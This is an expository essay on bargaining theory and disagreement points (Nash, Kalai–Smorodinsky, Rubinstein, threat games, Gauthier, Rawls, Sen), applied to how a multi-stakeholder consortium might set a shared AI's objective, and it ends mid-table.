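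Maximising the smallest fraction removes the need to hold the hospital back, but still allows it if results can be withheld, because the smallest fraction is 0.5 whether the hospital gets 0.5 or 1. The economist Haruo Imai settled such ties in 1983 by applying leximin to the fractions. Driesen (2015), in *Bargaining, Conditional Consistency, and Weighted Lexicographic Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions*, extends this approach to parties with unequal weights.

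Breaking ties restores efficiency but not full monotonicity. As Han and colleagues note, Alvin Roth proved in 1979 that with three or more parties, no rule can satisfy all four Kalai–Smorodinsky axioms. To see why, suppose an upgrade to the cluster lets both laboratories run their jobs on the same day, but only if the hospital gets nothing. The available outcomes are now (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0) and lotteries over them. The three parties are now interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency require 2/3 for each. The hospital drops from 1 to 2/3, even though every old option is still available and nobody's ideal has changed.

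The Nash solution gives the same result before and after the upgrade. The equal-gains rule would raise the hospital's utility from 0.5 to 2/3, but only because it wasted half of the hospital's benefit before the upgrade.

Imai's version satisfies a weaker form of monotonicity, which protects a party only if the new options leave the other parties' possible combinations of utilities unchanged. The cluster upgrade changes them, because it lets the two laboratories both have the day, which was impossible before. Unless it gives up efficiency or equal treatment, a consortium of three or more therefore can't promise its members that an upgrade will never leave one of them worse off.

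### Patience as bargaining power

The axioms do not describe how people negotiate. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) analysed two parties who take turns proposing how to divide a pie of size 1. The party receiving a proposal either accepts it or refuses and makes the next one.

Suppose each round of delay multiplies the value of any share by δ, a number between 0 and 1. A patient party has a δ close to 1. If both have the same δ, let s be the share that the proposer can keep. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer and gets s one round later, which is worth δs now. The proposer has to offer exactly that much, so

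s = 1 − δs, which gives s = 1/(1 + δ)

When δ is 0.5, the first proposer gets two thirds of the pie. Garrido-Merchán calculates that this share falls to 52.6% when δ is 0.9 and to 50.25% when it is 0.99. As the players lose less from delay between offers, the split approaches the Nash solution.

If the parties differ in patience, the first proposer gets

(1 − δ_2) / (1 − δ_1·δ_2)

where δ_1 belongs to the proposer and δ_2 to the responder. Suppose one party has a δ of 0.99 and the other 0.98. The more patient party gets about 67% if it proposes first and 66% if it proposes second, so a small difference in patience matters far more here than who starts. Rubinstein also considered parties who pay a fixed cost for each round instead. If the first proposer's cost is even slightly lower than the other's, it gets the whole pie.

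When parties differ in patience, the result approaches a weighted Nash solution as the time between offers shrinks. Kıbrıs calls the weights the parties' bargaining power. In the example they are about 2/3 and 1/3. The same formula can weight groups by their number of members, but here the weights come from the parties' patience.

Rubinstein's result supports the Nash solution only as a prediction of what bargainers will agree to. A cloud company with large reserves can wait a year for a shared AI more easily than a hospital that needs it now, so the company would probably negotiate better terms. But its ability to wait gives a developer no reason to favour its preferences when setting the AI's objective. Similarly, the finding that caution lowers a party's utility under Nash may describe real bargains well, but it is hard to defend as a principle for deciding whom an AI should serve.

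The axioms can be read as descriptions or as norms. Kalai and Smorodinsky presented theirs as describing "the behavior of players", while Han and colleagues use the same axioms as standards of fairness. Kıbrıs points out that an axiom may suit one application and not another. Nash justified symmetry by assuming equal bargaining skill. Real parties often lack this equality, but a developer can still adopt symmetry in order to treat them as equals. Efficiency is easy to accept as a norm, although real negotiations sometimes fail to achieve it. Monotonicity also seems stronger as a norm, because stakeholders could reasonably ask for protection against losing when the AI improves, even if they could not have won that protection by bargaining.

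Even as norms, the axioms leave out a lot. Kıbrıs notes that all these rules give the same answer to any two problems with the same feasible utilities and disagreement point, a property that the economist John Roemer and others have criticised. Two firms dividing advertising space could have the same numbers as two hospitals dividing an AI's help with urgent cases. A developer who thinks medical need should count for more in the second case has to build it into the weights or the list of permitted options, because neither formula has any other place to represent it.

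## Setting the point the parties fall back to without agreement

The consortium's bargaining results have mostly assumed that all three stakeholders get 0 if they fail to agree. Neither the Nash nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky formula determines these payoffs, so someone has to specify them. In a real negotiation, they would be what each stakeholder gets if the talks fail. But a developer who uses a formula to set an AI's objective may not be holding any talks, so there may be no fact about what each stakeholder would get without an agreement.

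### What exists now, or nothing at all

The status quo is the easiest fallback to observe, and it guarantees that any agreement will leave everyone at least as well off as today. But it also locks in any arrangement that is already efficient. If the consortium's AI already ran on X, then X would stay, as it would under a vote that required unanimity. All four objectives are efficient, so whoever installed the first one would have decided the outcome.

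The status quo may also differ from what would happen if the parties failed to agree. A hospital that refuses to share an AI this year will probably be using different technology in five years, and its competitors will have changed too.

The fallback could also be a world in which nobody builds the system, which is one way to read the zeros in the example. This works only if everyone wants a system. If stakeholder 2 valued having no system at 75, every objective on the list would give that stakeholder less, and there would be nothing to bargain over.

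The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy raised an extreme version of this objection, in which the parties are all of humanity and the fallback is a world without people. If one person prefers that empty world to every other, no outcome improves on the fallback for everybody, so the formula treats the empty world as the best available. She thinks most choices of fallback have the same problem.

### Each party building its own

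If the parties can leave, their outside options are a natural fallback, because a party may leave if an agreement gives it less than it could get elsewhere.

Suppose again that stakeholder 3's own smaller model would be worth 50 to it, while the other two would still get 0. X then drops out, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky ideals come from the three objectives that everyone would accept.

| Objective | Product of gains | Stakeholder 1's fraction | Stakeholder 2's fraction | Stakeholder 3's fraction | Smallest fraction |
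|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| W | 21,000 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Y | 36,000 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Z | 39,150 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The Nash solution moves from Y to Z, which raises stakeholder 3's utility from 60 to 95 and lowers stakeholder 1's from 60 to 15. Stakeholder 3 now gains only 10 over its fallback under Y but 45 under Z, and the ratio of those gains outweighs stakeholder 1's loss. The solution switches when stakeholder 3's fallback reaches about 49.

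The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to W instead. Losing X cuts stakeholder 1's ideal from 100 to 60, so the 20 it gets from W is a third of its ideal instead of a fifth. Stakeholder 3 gains only 5 from the change, while stakeholder 2 gains 10 even though its own position hasn't changed. The rule picks W when stakeholder 3's outside option is between 42.5 and 55. Above 55, this rule picks Z too.

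The calculation assumes that stakeholders 1 and 2 get nothing once stakeholder 3 leaves. If they could still adopt X together, the fallbacks would be 100, 45 and 50, and no shared objective would give every stakeholder at least their fallback. With three or more parties, a developer therefore has to predict what the remaining parties would do after each departure.

One way to avoid predicting coalitions is to assume that each party does what is best for itself. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* gives an example where this fails. Three players acting separately get 5, 5 and 15. If players 1 and 2 worked together instead of pursuing separate goals, they would get 8 each and player 3 would get 5. A stable agreement would have to give players 1 and 2 at least 8 each and player 3 at least 15, and no such agreement exists. The fallback includes a benefit to player 3 that the other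 two can remove by cooperating with each other.

The same work suggests a fallback that allows for this. Each party assumes that the others may form any coalition and choose any efficient deal for themselves, even the one that suits it least, but won't act purely to harm it. Player 3's fallback is then 5 instead of 15.

### Estimating an outside option

An AI consortium first needs to find out how good a model a party could run without the others. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, set a minimum. In May 2026, the research institute Epoch AI estimated how far these models trail closed ones. A developer could use such an estimate to identify the best open model available to a departing party, then allow for the cost of adapting and running it.

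To convert the lag in months into a utility, the developer could ask stakeholder 3 to compare its own model with a lottery between Z and no agreement. Stakeholder 3 values Z at 95 and no agreement at 0, so if it is indifferent when the chance of Z is 53%, its outside option is worth about 50.

The answer would have to be very precise. If stakeholder 3 said 51% instead, its outside option would be worth about 48 and the Nash solution would be Y instead of Z. Few people could tell those two lotteries apart, and a stakeholder that knew the formula would have reason to give the higher figure. The right answer also changes as open models improve, so the parties would have to agree on a date for the estimate.

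Open models also give an alternative to every party, not just to one of them. If one gave each party half of what it gets from its favourite objective, the fallbacks would be 50, 35 and 47.5, and Y would be the only objective that all three would accept. An outside option shifts the result towards its owner mainly when the other parties don't have one as good.

### The worst the others could do

A party's maximin utility is the most it can guarantee itself however the others behave. One advantage of using it as the fallback is that an agreement that gives every party at least this much can't leave anyone worse off than the worst they might have faced anyway. Maximin utility is also so low that the parties usually have plenty to gain from agreeing.

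Kosoy objects that for a group of people, this means starting from a world in which everyone else tries to make one person's life as bad as possible. Few people could survive alone against everybody, so the fallback could be far worse than death. A very low fallback also pushes the Nash solution towards the option with the largest sum, just as a lower zero does for the Nash welfare function. With every stakeholder's fallback at −150, the consortium would choose X, even though all three would be equally vulnerable.

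A milder version sets each party's fallback at its lowest utility from any option on the list. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, call this the anti-utopia point. They treat moral theories as the parties, to work out what someone should do when unsure which theory is right. For the consortium, the point is (15, 45, 40). X and Z each leave at least one stakeholder with no gain over this point, so the product of gains is zero for both. Y wins with a product of 13,500, against 3,125 for W.

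An option that nobody would choose can move the fallback point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grant-maker who is undecided between a moral view that counts all species and one that counts only humans. The numbers show the value of four proposals under each view.

| Proposal | All species | Humans only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
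| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals for migraine research | −50 | 0 |

Without the rat experiments, the fallback is (10, 0). If the two views have equal weight, the Nash solution is to eradicate the disease, which has a product of 45, while the other two options have products of zero. Adding the experiments lowers the fallback to (−50, 0) and makes cash transfers the solution, with a product of 600 against 585 for eradicating the disease. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking the lowest utilities only from Pareto-efficient options, which would return the fallback to (10, 0).

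### Nash's threat game

In some situations the parties can choose how bad the outcome will be if they fail to agree. Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten distinguished fixed threats, where the situation determines that outcome, from variable threats, where each party can commit to a form of retaliation. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) describes several theories of bargaining with variable threats, the first of which was Nash's.

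In Nash's 1953 theory, each of two players first commits to a threat, which is what it will do if the talks fail. The two threats together determine the disagreement point, and the players then get the Nash bargaining solution calculated from that point. The threats are in equilibrium when neither player could get a better final agreement by changing its own threat.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* includes an example that shows how a threat can pay. In each cell, player 1's utility comes first.

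| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B | Player 2: C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Player 1: top | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| Player 1: bottom | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

If each player tries only to maximize its own payoff, the only equilibrium is bottom and B, which gives both players 3. Bargaining from there would give them 4 each. In the threat game, player 2 commits to C, which would leave player 2 with only 2 and player 1 with at most −3. From (−3, 2), the Nash solution gives player 2 an expected 4.75 and player 1 an expected 2.5, which is less than the 3 player 1 would have received without any bargaining.

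The same effect occurs in the consortium. Suppose stakeholder 1 depends on a licence that stakeholder 3 holds, and stakeholder 3 could cancel it if talks fail, leaving stakeholder 1 with −100. Stakeholder 3 would still get 0, so the fallback is (−100, 0, 0).

| Objective | Product of gains | Smallest fraction of ideal gain |
|---|---:|---:|
| W | 546,000 | 0.60 |
| X | 360,000 | 0.42 |
| Y | 576,000 | 0.63 |
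| Z | 633,650 | 0.58 |

The Nash solution moves to Z again, although stakeholder 3 is no better off alone than before. With a fallback of 0, stakeholder 1's gain from Z was a quarter of its gain from Y. With a fallback of −100, its gains are 115 from Z and 160 from Y, so its loss from switching to Z has much less weight in the formula. A threatened loss of about 70 would be enough to move the solution to Z. The threat would also work if cancelling the licence left stakeholder 3 worse off by almost 20.

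The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution stays at Y, but it would move to W if the threatened loss exceeded about 117 and to Z if it exceeded about 169. If stakeholder 1 could threaten an equal loss of 100 in return, the Nash solution would go back to Y. Each party therefore has a reason to acquire ways of hurting the others, even if it never intends to use them.

Giving a vulnerable party more weight may not protect it. Suppose two parties can choose either party's favourite option or a lottery between them, and each gets 1 from its own favourite and 0 from the other's. One party has 99% of the weight. If both fallbacks are 0, that party gets its favourite with 99% probability. But a condition derived by Greaves and Cotton-Barratt implies that it never gets its favourite if its own fallback is below −99 and the other party's is still 0. They worry about this in moral reasoning, where a theory that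 someone considers very unlikely could determine that person's actions.

Nash supported his solution with both axioms and a model of how the players negotiate. The model assumes that players can commit to carrying out a threat even when doing so would hurt them. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* doubts that people can credibly do this, and adds that rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion. There is a further reason not to set an AI's fallback with the threat game. The developer doesn't have to predict who would win a fight, and using the threat game would reward the parties for preparing for one.

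### Threats when the parties can pay each other

Kalai and Kalai show that when two players can make side payments, the main theories of variable threats all give the same answer. They call it the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value. It splits a game into a part where the players share an interest and a part where one's gain is the other's loss. If a and b are the players' payoffs in money, player 1's value is

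the largest possible (a + b)/2, plus the value to player 1 of a contest over (a − b)/2

Player 2 gets the first term minus the second. In the hypothetical contest, player 1 tries to maximize the difference and player 2 tries to minimize it.

In the simplest example, player 1 can decline, which gives both players $0, or make a sacrifice that costs it $1 and earns player 2 $3. The best joint total is $2, or $1 each if split equally. In the contest, player 1 would decline, because sacrificing would put it $4 behind, so the contest is worth $0 and the equal split stands. To reach it, player 1 makes the sacrifice and player 2 pays it $2.

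In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, the pseudonymous forum writer Diffractor objects that the contest rewards cruelty. If a player discovers a way to do $1,000 of damage to the other at no cost to itself, the coco value entitles that player to a payment of $500 for not doing so.

Diffractor traces this to the axiom that having more actions to choose from can't make a player worse off. Nash's theory of threats relies on a similar axiom. Diffractor's counterexample is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve. If one car has no steering wheel, through no fault of its driver, any sensible opponent will swerve. If that driver had a steering wheel, the opponent could demand that they swerve some of the time, so the extra option would leave the driver worse off. The axiom treats a player who chooses to be dangerous like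 one who can't help it, but people may be willing to make concessions only to the second.

Diffractor instead proposes a fallback that each player would want to carry out. The fallback is a correlated equilibrium, a joint plan that gives no player a reason to depart from its own part. The plan may depend on a shared random signal, such as a traffic light. The players then split equally whatever they gain over that plan. This would exclude a threat that hurts the player making it, such as C in the earlier table. It wouldn't necessarily exclude stakeholder 3's threat to cancel the licence, because stakeholder 3 gets 0 whether or not it carries out the threat.

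Diffractor acknowledges two problems. A game usually has many correlated equilibria, and there is no agreed way to choose among them. With more than two players, it is also unclear how much a coalition could get for itself, because that depends on whether everyone else cooperates. A commenter proposed using what actually happens when bargaining breaks down as the fallback. But nobody observes this if the parties always agree, so the fallback would have to come from cases in which talks had failed.

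Diffractor later developed a more threat-resistant solution called the ROSE value, which doesn't change when players gain the ability to destroy one another's utility. One reader pointed out that if a baker has already made a loaf and can only sell it or throw it away, the customer owes about one cent under this rule, however much the ingredients cost. The baker can recover that cost only by agreeing a price before baking. A laboratory that had already paid to train a model might face the same problem if it offered to share the model. Diffractor thinks the ROSE value may still not be threat-proof enough.

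The coco value applies to two players, but *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) defines a value for any number of players. One of its axioms is that if no group of players has an effective threat, everyone gets the same amount.

### A random dictator

A developer could avoid basing the fallback on threats or outside options by imagining that the parties draw lots and the winner chooses the objective. Each party's fallback then depends on everyone's preferences and weights but not on anyone's power. In the consortium, X, W and Z would each have a one-in-three chance, which gives average utilities of (45, 57.7, 66.7).

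None of the four objectives gives every stakeholder that much. Y comes closest, but stakeholder 3 would get 60 instead of 66.7. The consortium can't use lotteries, so with this fallback it would have no agreement. If it could use them, a lottery of 60% Y, 30% Z and 10% X would give (50.5, 57.9, 68.5), which is better for everyone than the fallback. The Nash solution would be a lottery of about 74% Y and 26% Z. Lotteries can improve on the fallback because a random dictator would never pick Y, which is nobody's first choice.

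The method still gives extreme preferences some influence. If one party in a hundred wanted to ruin the other 99, the fallback would include a 1% chance of their ruin. The fallback is also undefined when a party has two equally preferred favourites that other parties value differently.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this fallback for moral uncertainty, where each theory's chance of being the dictator equals the person's confidence in it. They also prove that the random dictator can result from a bargain. When two theories disagree about two options and the fallback gives each theory its worse option, the Nash solution is this lottery.

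That result causes trouble when somebody faces several decisions. In another of their examples, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to efforts to reduce the risk of human extinction. She divides her confidence equally between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality.

| | Utilitarian | Common sense |
|---|---:|---:|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
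| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If the theories bargain over each decision separately, Jenny should toss a coin for both, and each theory's expected payoff is 0. If they bargain over both decisions together, she should let two people die and spend the money on extinction risk. Each theory's payoff is then 9, because she follows each one on the decision that matters more to it.

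A developer faces the same issue when it divides an AI's behaviour into separate questions, such as which requests to refuse and whose work to do first. Bargaining over everything at once allows the most trades, but nobody can list every decision an AI will make. If the parties hold several smaller bargains instead, somebody has to choose which questions each one covers, and that choice can change the result.

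Partly for this reason, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer to put the theories on a common scale and choose the option with the highest average score, weighted by confidence in each theory. Their other main objection is that when someone is torn between giving to poverty relief and to animal welfare, the Nash solution can treat splitting the money as no better than tossing a coin to decide which cause gets all of it. They doubt that people who like to split would agree.

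### Kosoy's recursive rule

Kosoy addresses the problem of the person who prefers an empty world by deriving the fallback from the best outcomes for smaller groups. The best outcome for a group of one is that person's favourite. For a larger group, the rule removes each member in turn and finds the best outcome for those who remain. Each person's fallback is the lowest utility they would get from any of these outcomes. The rule then defines the whole group's best outcome as the Nash solution with these fallbacks. Taking the lowest utility ensures that some feasible outcome gives everyone at least their fallback.

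Suppose n people each get 1 if they exist and 0 if they don't, and one more person loses 1 for each of them who exists. Without the hostile person, all n would exist, so that person's fallback is −n. Each of the others has a fallback of 0, because they don't exist in the outcome for the group without them. If each exists with probability p, the product of gains is

p^n × (n − np)

This is largest when p = n/(n + 1). With nine ordinary people, each has a 90% chance of existing, and with 999 the chance is 99.9%. The hostile person still has some influence but can no longer veto the outcome.

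The result doesn't depend on what people could do to one another if talks failed, so threats don't affect it. Outside options don't either. But as one critic noted, imagining worlds without particular people is an uncomfortable way to decide how to treat them. Kosoy's variant keeps everybody in the world and sets each person's fallback to what would happen if an AI served everyone else. A person whom the others hate could then have a fallback worse than death.

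When the variant is applied to the consortium, stakeholders 1, 2 and 3 would choose X, W and Z respectively if each acted alone. Stakeholder 1 would agree on Y with either of the others. Stakeholders 2 and 3 would tie between W and Z, because each of these outcomes gives one of them no gain over its fallback. When outcomes tie, the rule uses the lower utility, so the fallbacks for the full consortium are 15, 58 and 60. Only W gives all three stakeholders more than their fallbacks, so the variant selects W even though stakeholder 1 gets just 20.

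If lotteries were allowed, the result would be Y with a probability of about 56% and Z otherwise, which gives stakeholder 1 about 40. The rule is therefore risky with a short list of options. It is also laborious, because it needs an answer for every group, and the number of groups grows from seven with three parties to more than a million with 20.

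## Whether better outside options should buy more influence

Counting stakeholder 3's outside option of 50 as its disagreement utility moves the Nash solution from Y to Z, although stakeholder 3 has added nothing to the shared AI and can just manage better without it. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether a fair agreement should reward a better outside option.

### Parties who could do better alone will leave

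The practical case for counting outside options is that an agreement won't hold if some party could do better without it. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* gives the example of two gunners in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 2 if both stay at their guns and 1 if both flee. If only one flees, he gets 3 and the other gets 0. Neither will accept a deal worth less than the 1 he gets when both flee.

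Many deals meet that minimum. The gunners could roll two dice, with one fleeing if the total is 6 or less and the other fleeing if it is higher. They would then expect 1.25 and 1.75. So the need for stability sets a minimum for each party but doesn't settle how to share the gains above it. Stakeholder 3 would stay in the consortium for anything above 50, so stability alone can't justify giving it the 95 it would get from Z.

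Stability can even count against rewarding outside options. If stakeholder 3's fallback is just below the level at which the Nash solution switches to Z, a slightly better open model could raise it past that level and overturn the agreement. The political philosopher Brian Barry similarly objected to treating justice as a bargain between self-interested parties, because whoever gains power then has a reason to reopen the terms.

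### Keeping potential rivals in one project

Critch and Krueger give a safety reason for sharing control. If several parties can't share control of one powerful AI, each has some reason to race to build its own first. An AI that reflects the values of several parties relieves some of this pressure. They also expect joint oversight to discourage risks to public safety, because a group that wants to take such a risk for its political agenda must first persuade another group that shares the danger. They warn, though, that the partners may collude against everyone else.

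The parties best able to start a race also have the best outside options, so a consortium has good reason to keep them inside. But a race would make those options worth less. Suppose stakeholder 3 estimated its outside option at 50 by assuming that the others won't respond when it leaves. If its departure would instead start a race with a one-in-five chance of an accident worth −100 to it, leaving would be worth only 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 20. Even X, which gives it 40, would be enough to keep it. Giving more influence to parties with better outside options would also give every party a reason to invest in a rival system.

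### Justice as mutual advantage

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) makes outside options part of justice. Gauthier derived moral rules from what rational people would agree to for their own benefit, and tried to show that they would also have reason to keep the agreement. His rational person is a "constrained maximizer", who cooperates with others of the same disposition even when cheating would bring a greater benefit. This disposition is rational only if cooperation leaves the person better off overall, so someone who would do better without an agreement has no reason to respect it.

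On this view, the parties should share only what cooperation adds. Stakeholder 3 could get 50 without an agreement, so the others have no claim on its first 50. For two parties, Gauthier's way of sharing the rest matches the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics*.

This reasoning suits money better than it suits an AI's objective. If three partners have 180 to share, one can take 50 and the others can still divide 130. But the consortium can use the objective to reward stakeholder 3 only by choosing one that treats stakeholder 1 worse. If stakeholder 3 deserves a reward for what it brings, the consortium could give it a payment or a larger share of the revenue without changing how the AI treats anyone else.

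The economist James Buchanan went further than Gauthier. In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), he started from the balance that people would reach by producing, stealing and defending what they have. Because fighting is wasteful, they then agree to disarm on terms that reflect how each would have fared in the fight. Buchanan accepted that the terms could resemble slavery, with the weak working for the strong in return for slightly more than subsistence.

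*Rules and Justice*, a chapter in a later book by Buchanan and Geoffrey Brennan, holds that what justice requires depends on which rules people have agreed to. Within an established order, those rules have moral force "more or less whatever those rules happen to be". This explains why a consortium member shouldn't break the agreement as soon as it would benefit from doing so. It is much less helpful to a developer who is still choosing the rules, since the parties haven't yet agreed to anything.

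### Matthew and Luke

Richard Braithwaite (1955), in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, applied bargaining theory to two neighbours who disturb each other with their music. Luke plays classical piano, Matthew plays jazz trumpet, and they have to decide who plays on which evenings. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), gives their utilities as follows.

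| Evening | Luke | Matthew |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both play | 0 | 1/9 |
| Neither plays | 1/6 | 0 |
| Only Matthew plays | 1/2 | 1 |
| Only Luke plays | 1 | 2/9 |

If Luke and Matthew can't agree, both play at the same time. That is the worst outcome for Luke but not for Matthew, who likes silence even less. Matthew can therefore hold out for better terms, which gives him what philosophers call a threat advantage. Braithwaite gave Matthew 26 evenings to play for every 17 of Luke's.

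Patrick Suppes (1958), in his *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, explains that Braithwaite first needed a common unit of utility. Each man has a prudential strategy, which guarantees him as much utility as possible, and a counter-prudential strategy, which limits the other man's utility as much as possible. Braithwaite assumed that each man would gain the same amount by switching from his prudential to his counter-prudential strategy while the other stayed with his prudential one. With the utilities in the table, this makes one unit of Matthew's utility worth 1.2 units of Luke's.

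The next step is a contest in which each man tries to get as far ahead of the other as he can. Both do this by playing every evening, so the contest ends in noise. From there they move to the efficient timetable that keeps the difference between them the same, which means that both gain equally. If Luke has a share x of the evenings, equal gains require

(1 + x)/2 = 1.2 × (8 − 7x)/9

and x is 17/43. Suppes admired the attempt but doubted that the musicians would find the geometrical arguments for the common unit persuasive.

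Other bargaining rules favour Matthew too. With the same noise as the fallback, the Nash solution gives Luke 1 evening in 14, or 3 in 42, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives him 4 in 11. (For the latter, the encyclopedia's notes print 4/14 for Luke and 7/14 for Matthew, which don't add up to 1.) If silence were the fallback, the Nash solution would give Luke 13 evenings in 42. He therefore loses 10 evenings in 42 because of the threat of noise, even though he and Matthew like each other's music as much as before.

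### Rawls's reply

Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), rejects this kind of reasoning, writing that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice". A principle of justice has to rank competing claims. Trial by combat also does this by producing a winner, but people adopt principles of justice to avoid settling claims by force and cunning. The ranking therefore has to rest on facts about people that don't depend on their social position or their ability to intimidate.

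Rawls changed Braithwaite's example so that Matthew plays the drums and doesn't care whether Luke is playing, while Luke plays violin sonatas. Matthew then gets everything he wants even when both play at once, so he has no reason to give up any evenings, and under Braithwaite's method it would be fair for him to play whenever he likes. Rawls concluded that the method lacked a morally acceptable status quo from which to bargain.

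His own starting point is the original position, an imagined situation in which people choose principles without knowing their class, wealth, talents or attitude to risk. Since they don't know how they would fare without an agreement, they can't use a better outside option to demand more. For the consortium, this would mean choosing a rule before anyone knows which organisation will be able to build its own model.

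Gauthier's followers can answer that real people do know their positions, so a strong party may ask why it should honour an agreement it would have made only in ignorance. Rawls can reply that this question is about motivation, and that a party's unwillingness to accept less doesn't make its share fair. A developer has to consider both fairness and motivation, because a fair objective may never be used to train a model if it drives away a partner the project needs.

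### The starving worker

In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Amartya Sen objects to the Nash solution itself. Where jobs are scarce, workers may accept terrible wages because they would otherwise starve. Both sides gain from the deal, and the formula may even divide their gains symmetrically. Sen thought the workers could still be exploited, because the formula takes their desperate position as its starting point.

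An invented case shows how much the starting point matters. A worker and an employer can together produce 100. The employer's utility equals the money it keeps, and the worker's equals the square root of the wage. If the worker has no other income, the Nash wage is about 33. If the same worker could earn 50 elsewhere, the Nash wage is about 74, even though the work and its value to the employer are the same.

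Sen's argument separates whether someone should accept an offer from whether the offer is fair. A low wage may be unfair and still be better for the worker than no job. Similarly, a clinic that can't afford its own AI might sensibly join a consortium whose model mostly serves richer hospitals. If the developer then uses a bargaining formula to set the model's objective, the clinic's consent doesn't prove that it got a fair share.

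### People with nothing to withhold

Unlike workers, who can offer labour, some stakeholders have nothing that the others need. David Hume imagined rational creatures who lived among humans but were too weak to resist them or even to make them feel the effects of their resentment. He thought humans would owe these creatures gentle treatment but not justice. Gauthier accepted a similar limit and placed animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities outside a morality based on mutual benefit.

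The limit also affects the consortium. Suppose a patients' group wants a say, but the three organisations could adopt Y without it and get 60 each. If these are their disagreement utilities, W, X and Z each give at least one organisation less than 60, so only Y remains. The patients' preferences make no difference, even if Y would harm them and some other objective would help them greatly.

Barry considered this exclusion a decisive fault in justice as mutual advantage. He defended justice as impartiality, which requires terms that nobody could reasonably reject. By that standard, the patients' lack of leverage does not justify dismissing their complaint. Critics of impartiality reply that people disagree about what is reasonable, whereas an outside option is at least a fact that someone can try to measure. But stakeholder 3's option is hard to measure to within a point or two, which weakens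 that advantage.

### Work, luck and the power to harm

People tend to object less to an advantage that a party worked for than to one it got by luck or by hurting others. Stakeholder 3 may have its advantage because its engineers spent years building the smaller model, because it happens to own a site with cheap electricity, or because it took data from the other two.

Gauthier tried to exclude harm with a condition adapted from John Locke. His proviso forbids people to improve their own position by worsening someone else's, except to avoid a loss of their own. A person worsens another's position by leaving them with less than they would have had in that person's absence. A party's outside option may therefore include what it could make by its own efforts, including the benefits of natural talent, but not the proceeds of theft or coercion.

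Gauthier illustrated the reason with a story about masters who offer to free their slaves if the slaves keep serving them. The masters save the cost of coercion and the slaves escape the whip, so both sides appear to gain. Once free, the slaves stop serving, because only the whip had made the terms acceptable. Gauthier concluded that people won't willingly keep an agreement that rewards earlier coercion.

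The proviso would remove the threat to cancel stakeholder 1's licence if cancellation would leave stakeholder 1 worse off than if stakeholder 3 had never existed. Stakeholder 1's fallback would then return from −100 to 0, and the Nash solution from Z to Y. But if stakeholder 3 invented the technology, there would have been no licence without stakeholder 3, so cancelling it may only withdraw a benefit. Whether the proviso applies could change again if stakeholder 1 had shut down its own system because it relied on the licence. To apply the proviso, the parties would have to agree on what would have happened without stakeholder 3.

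The case of Matthew and Luke raises another problem. If either man were absent, the other would play alone every evening and have a utility of 1, but no timetable can give both of them that much. Gauthier could answer that Matthew doesn't gain *by* making Luke worse off, since he would play just as happily if Luke's flat were empty. That answer may clear Matthew of wrongdoing, but it also lets him keep the bargaining advantage that his noise gives him.

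Buchanan's work suggests a more basic criticism. The slaves can refuse only because the masters have given up force, so masters who can keep using it may have no reason to accept the proviso. Rawls would object that the proviso excludes too little. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes a later passage in which Rawls says that fair conditions must eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up over time in any society, including those from political power, wealth and native endowments. Cheap electricity would hardly pass this test, and even the engineers' talent might not.

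Excluding every threat isn't neutral either. *Just Threats* argues that weaker parties benefit when they can draw red lines and back them with credible threats. For instance, small hospitals might jointly threaten to withhold patient records unless the AI prioritises urgent cases. A rule that ignored this threat but counted a rich laboratory's ability to build its own model would favour the laboratory.

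### Counting an outside option only as a minimum

The economists Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton gave outside options a more limited role. Under the outside-option principle, an option worse than what a party would get anyway does not affect the bargain. A better option raises the party's share only to that option's value.

The reason comes from Rubinstein's model of alternating offers, in which two equally patient parties each get about half of a pie of size 1 if little time passes between offers. If one party can refuse an offer and leave for an option worth 0.3, its threat to leave isn't credible, because it can expect about 0.5 by staying. If the option is worth 0.6, the threat is credible and the other party has to offer 0.6.

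| Outside option | Share if the option is only a minimum | Share if the option is the disagreement point |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.80 |

This prediction depends on how talks fail. If each refusal risks ending the negotiations and leaving both parties with their outside options, those options do act as a disagreement point. The principle is therefore more accurate when the parties choose when to leave than when they might lose the deal by accident.

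A developer can apply the idea without predicting anything. The developer uses outside options only as a participation constraint, ruling out any objective that gives a stakeholder less than their outside option, and then picks the remaining objective with the largest Nash product, measured from the original zero.

| Stakeholder 3's outside option | Objectives left | Winner measured from zero | Winner measured from the option |
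|---:|---|---|---|
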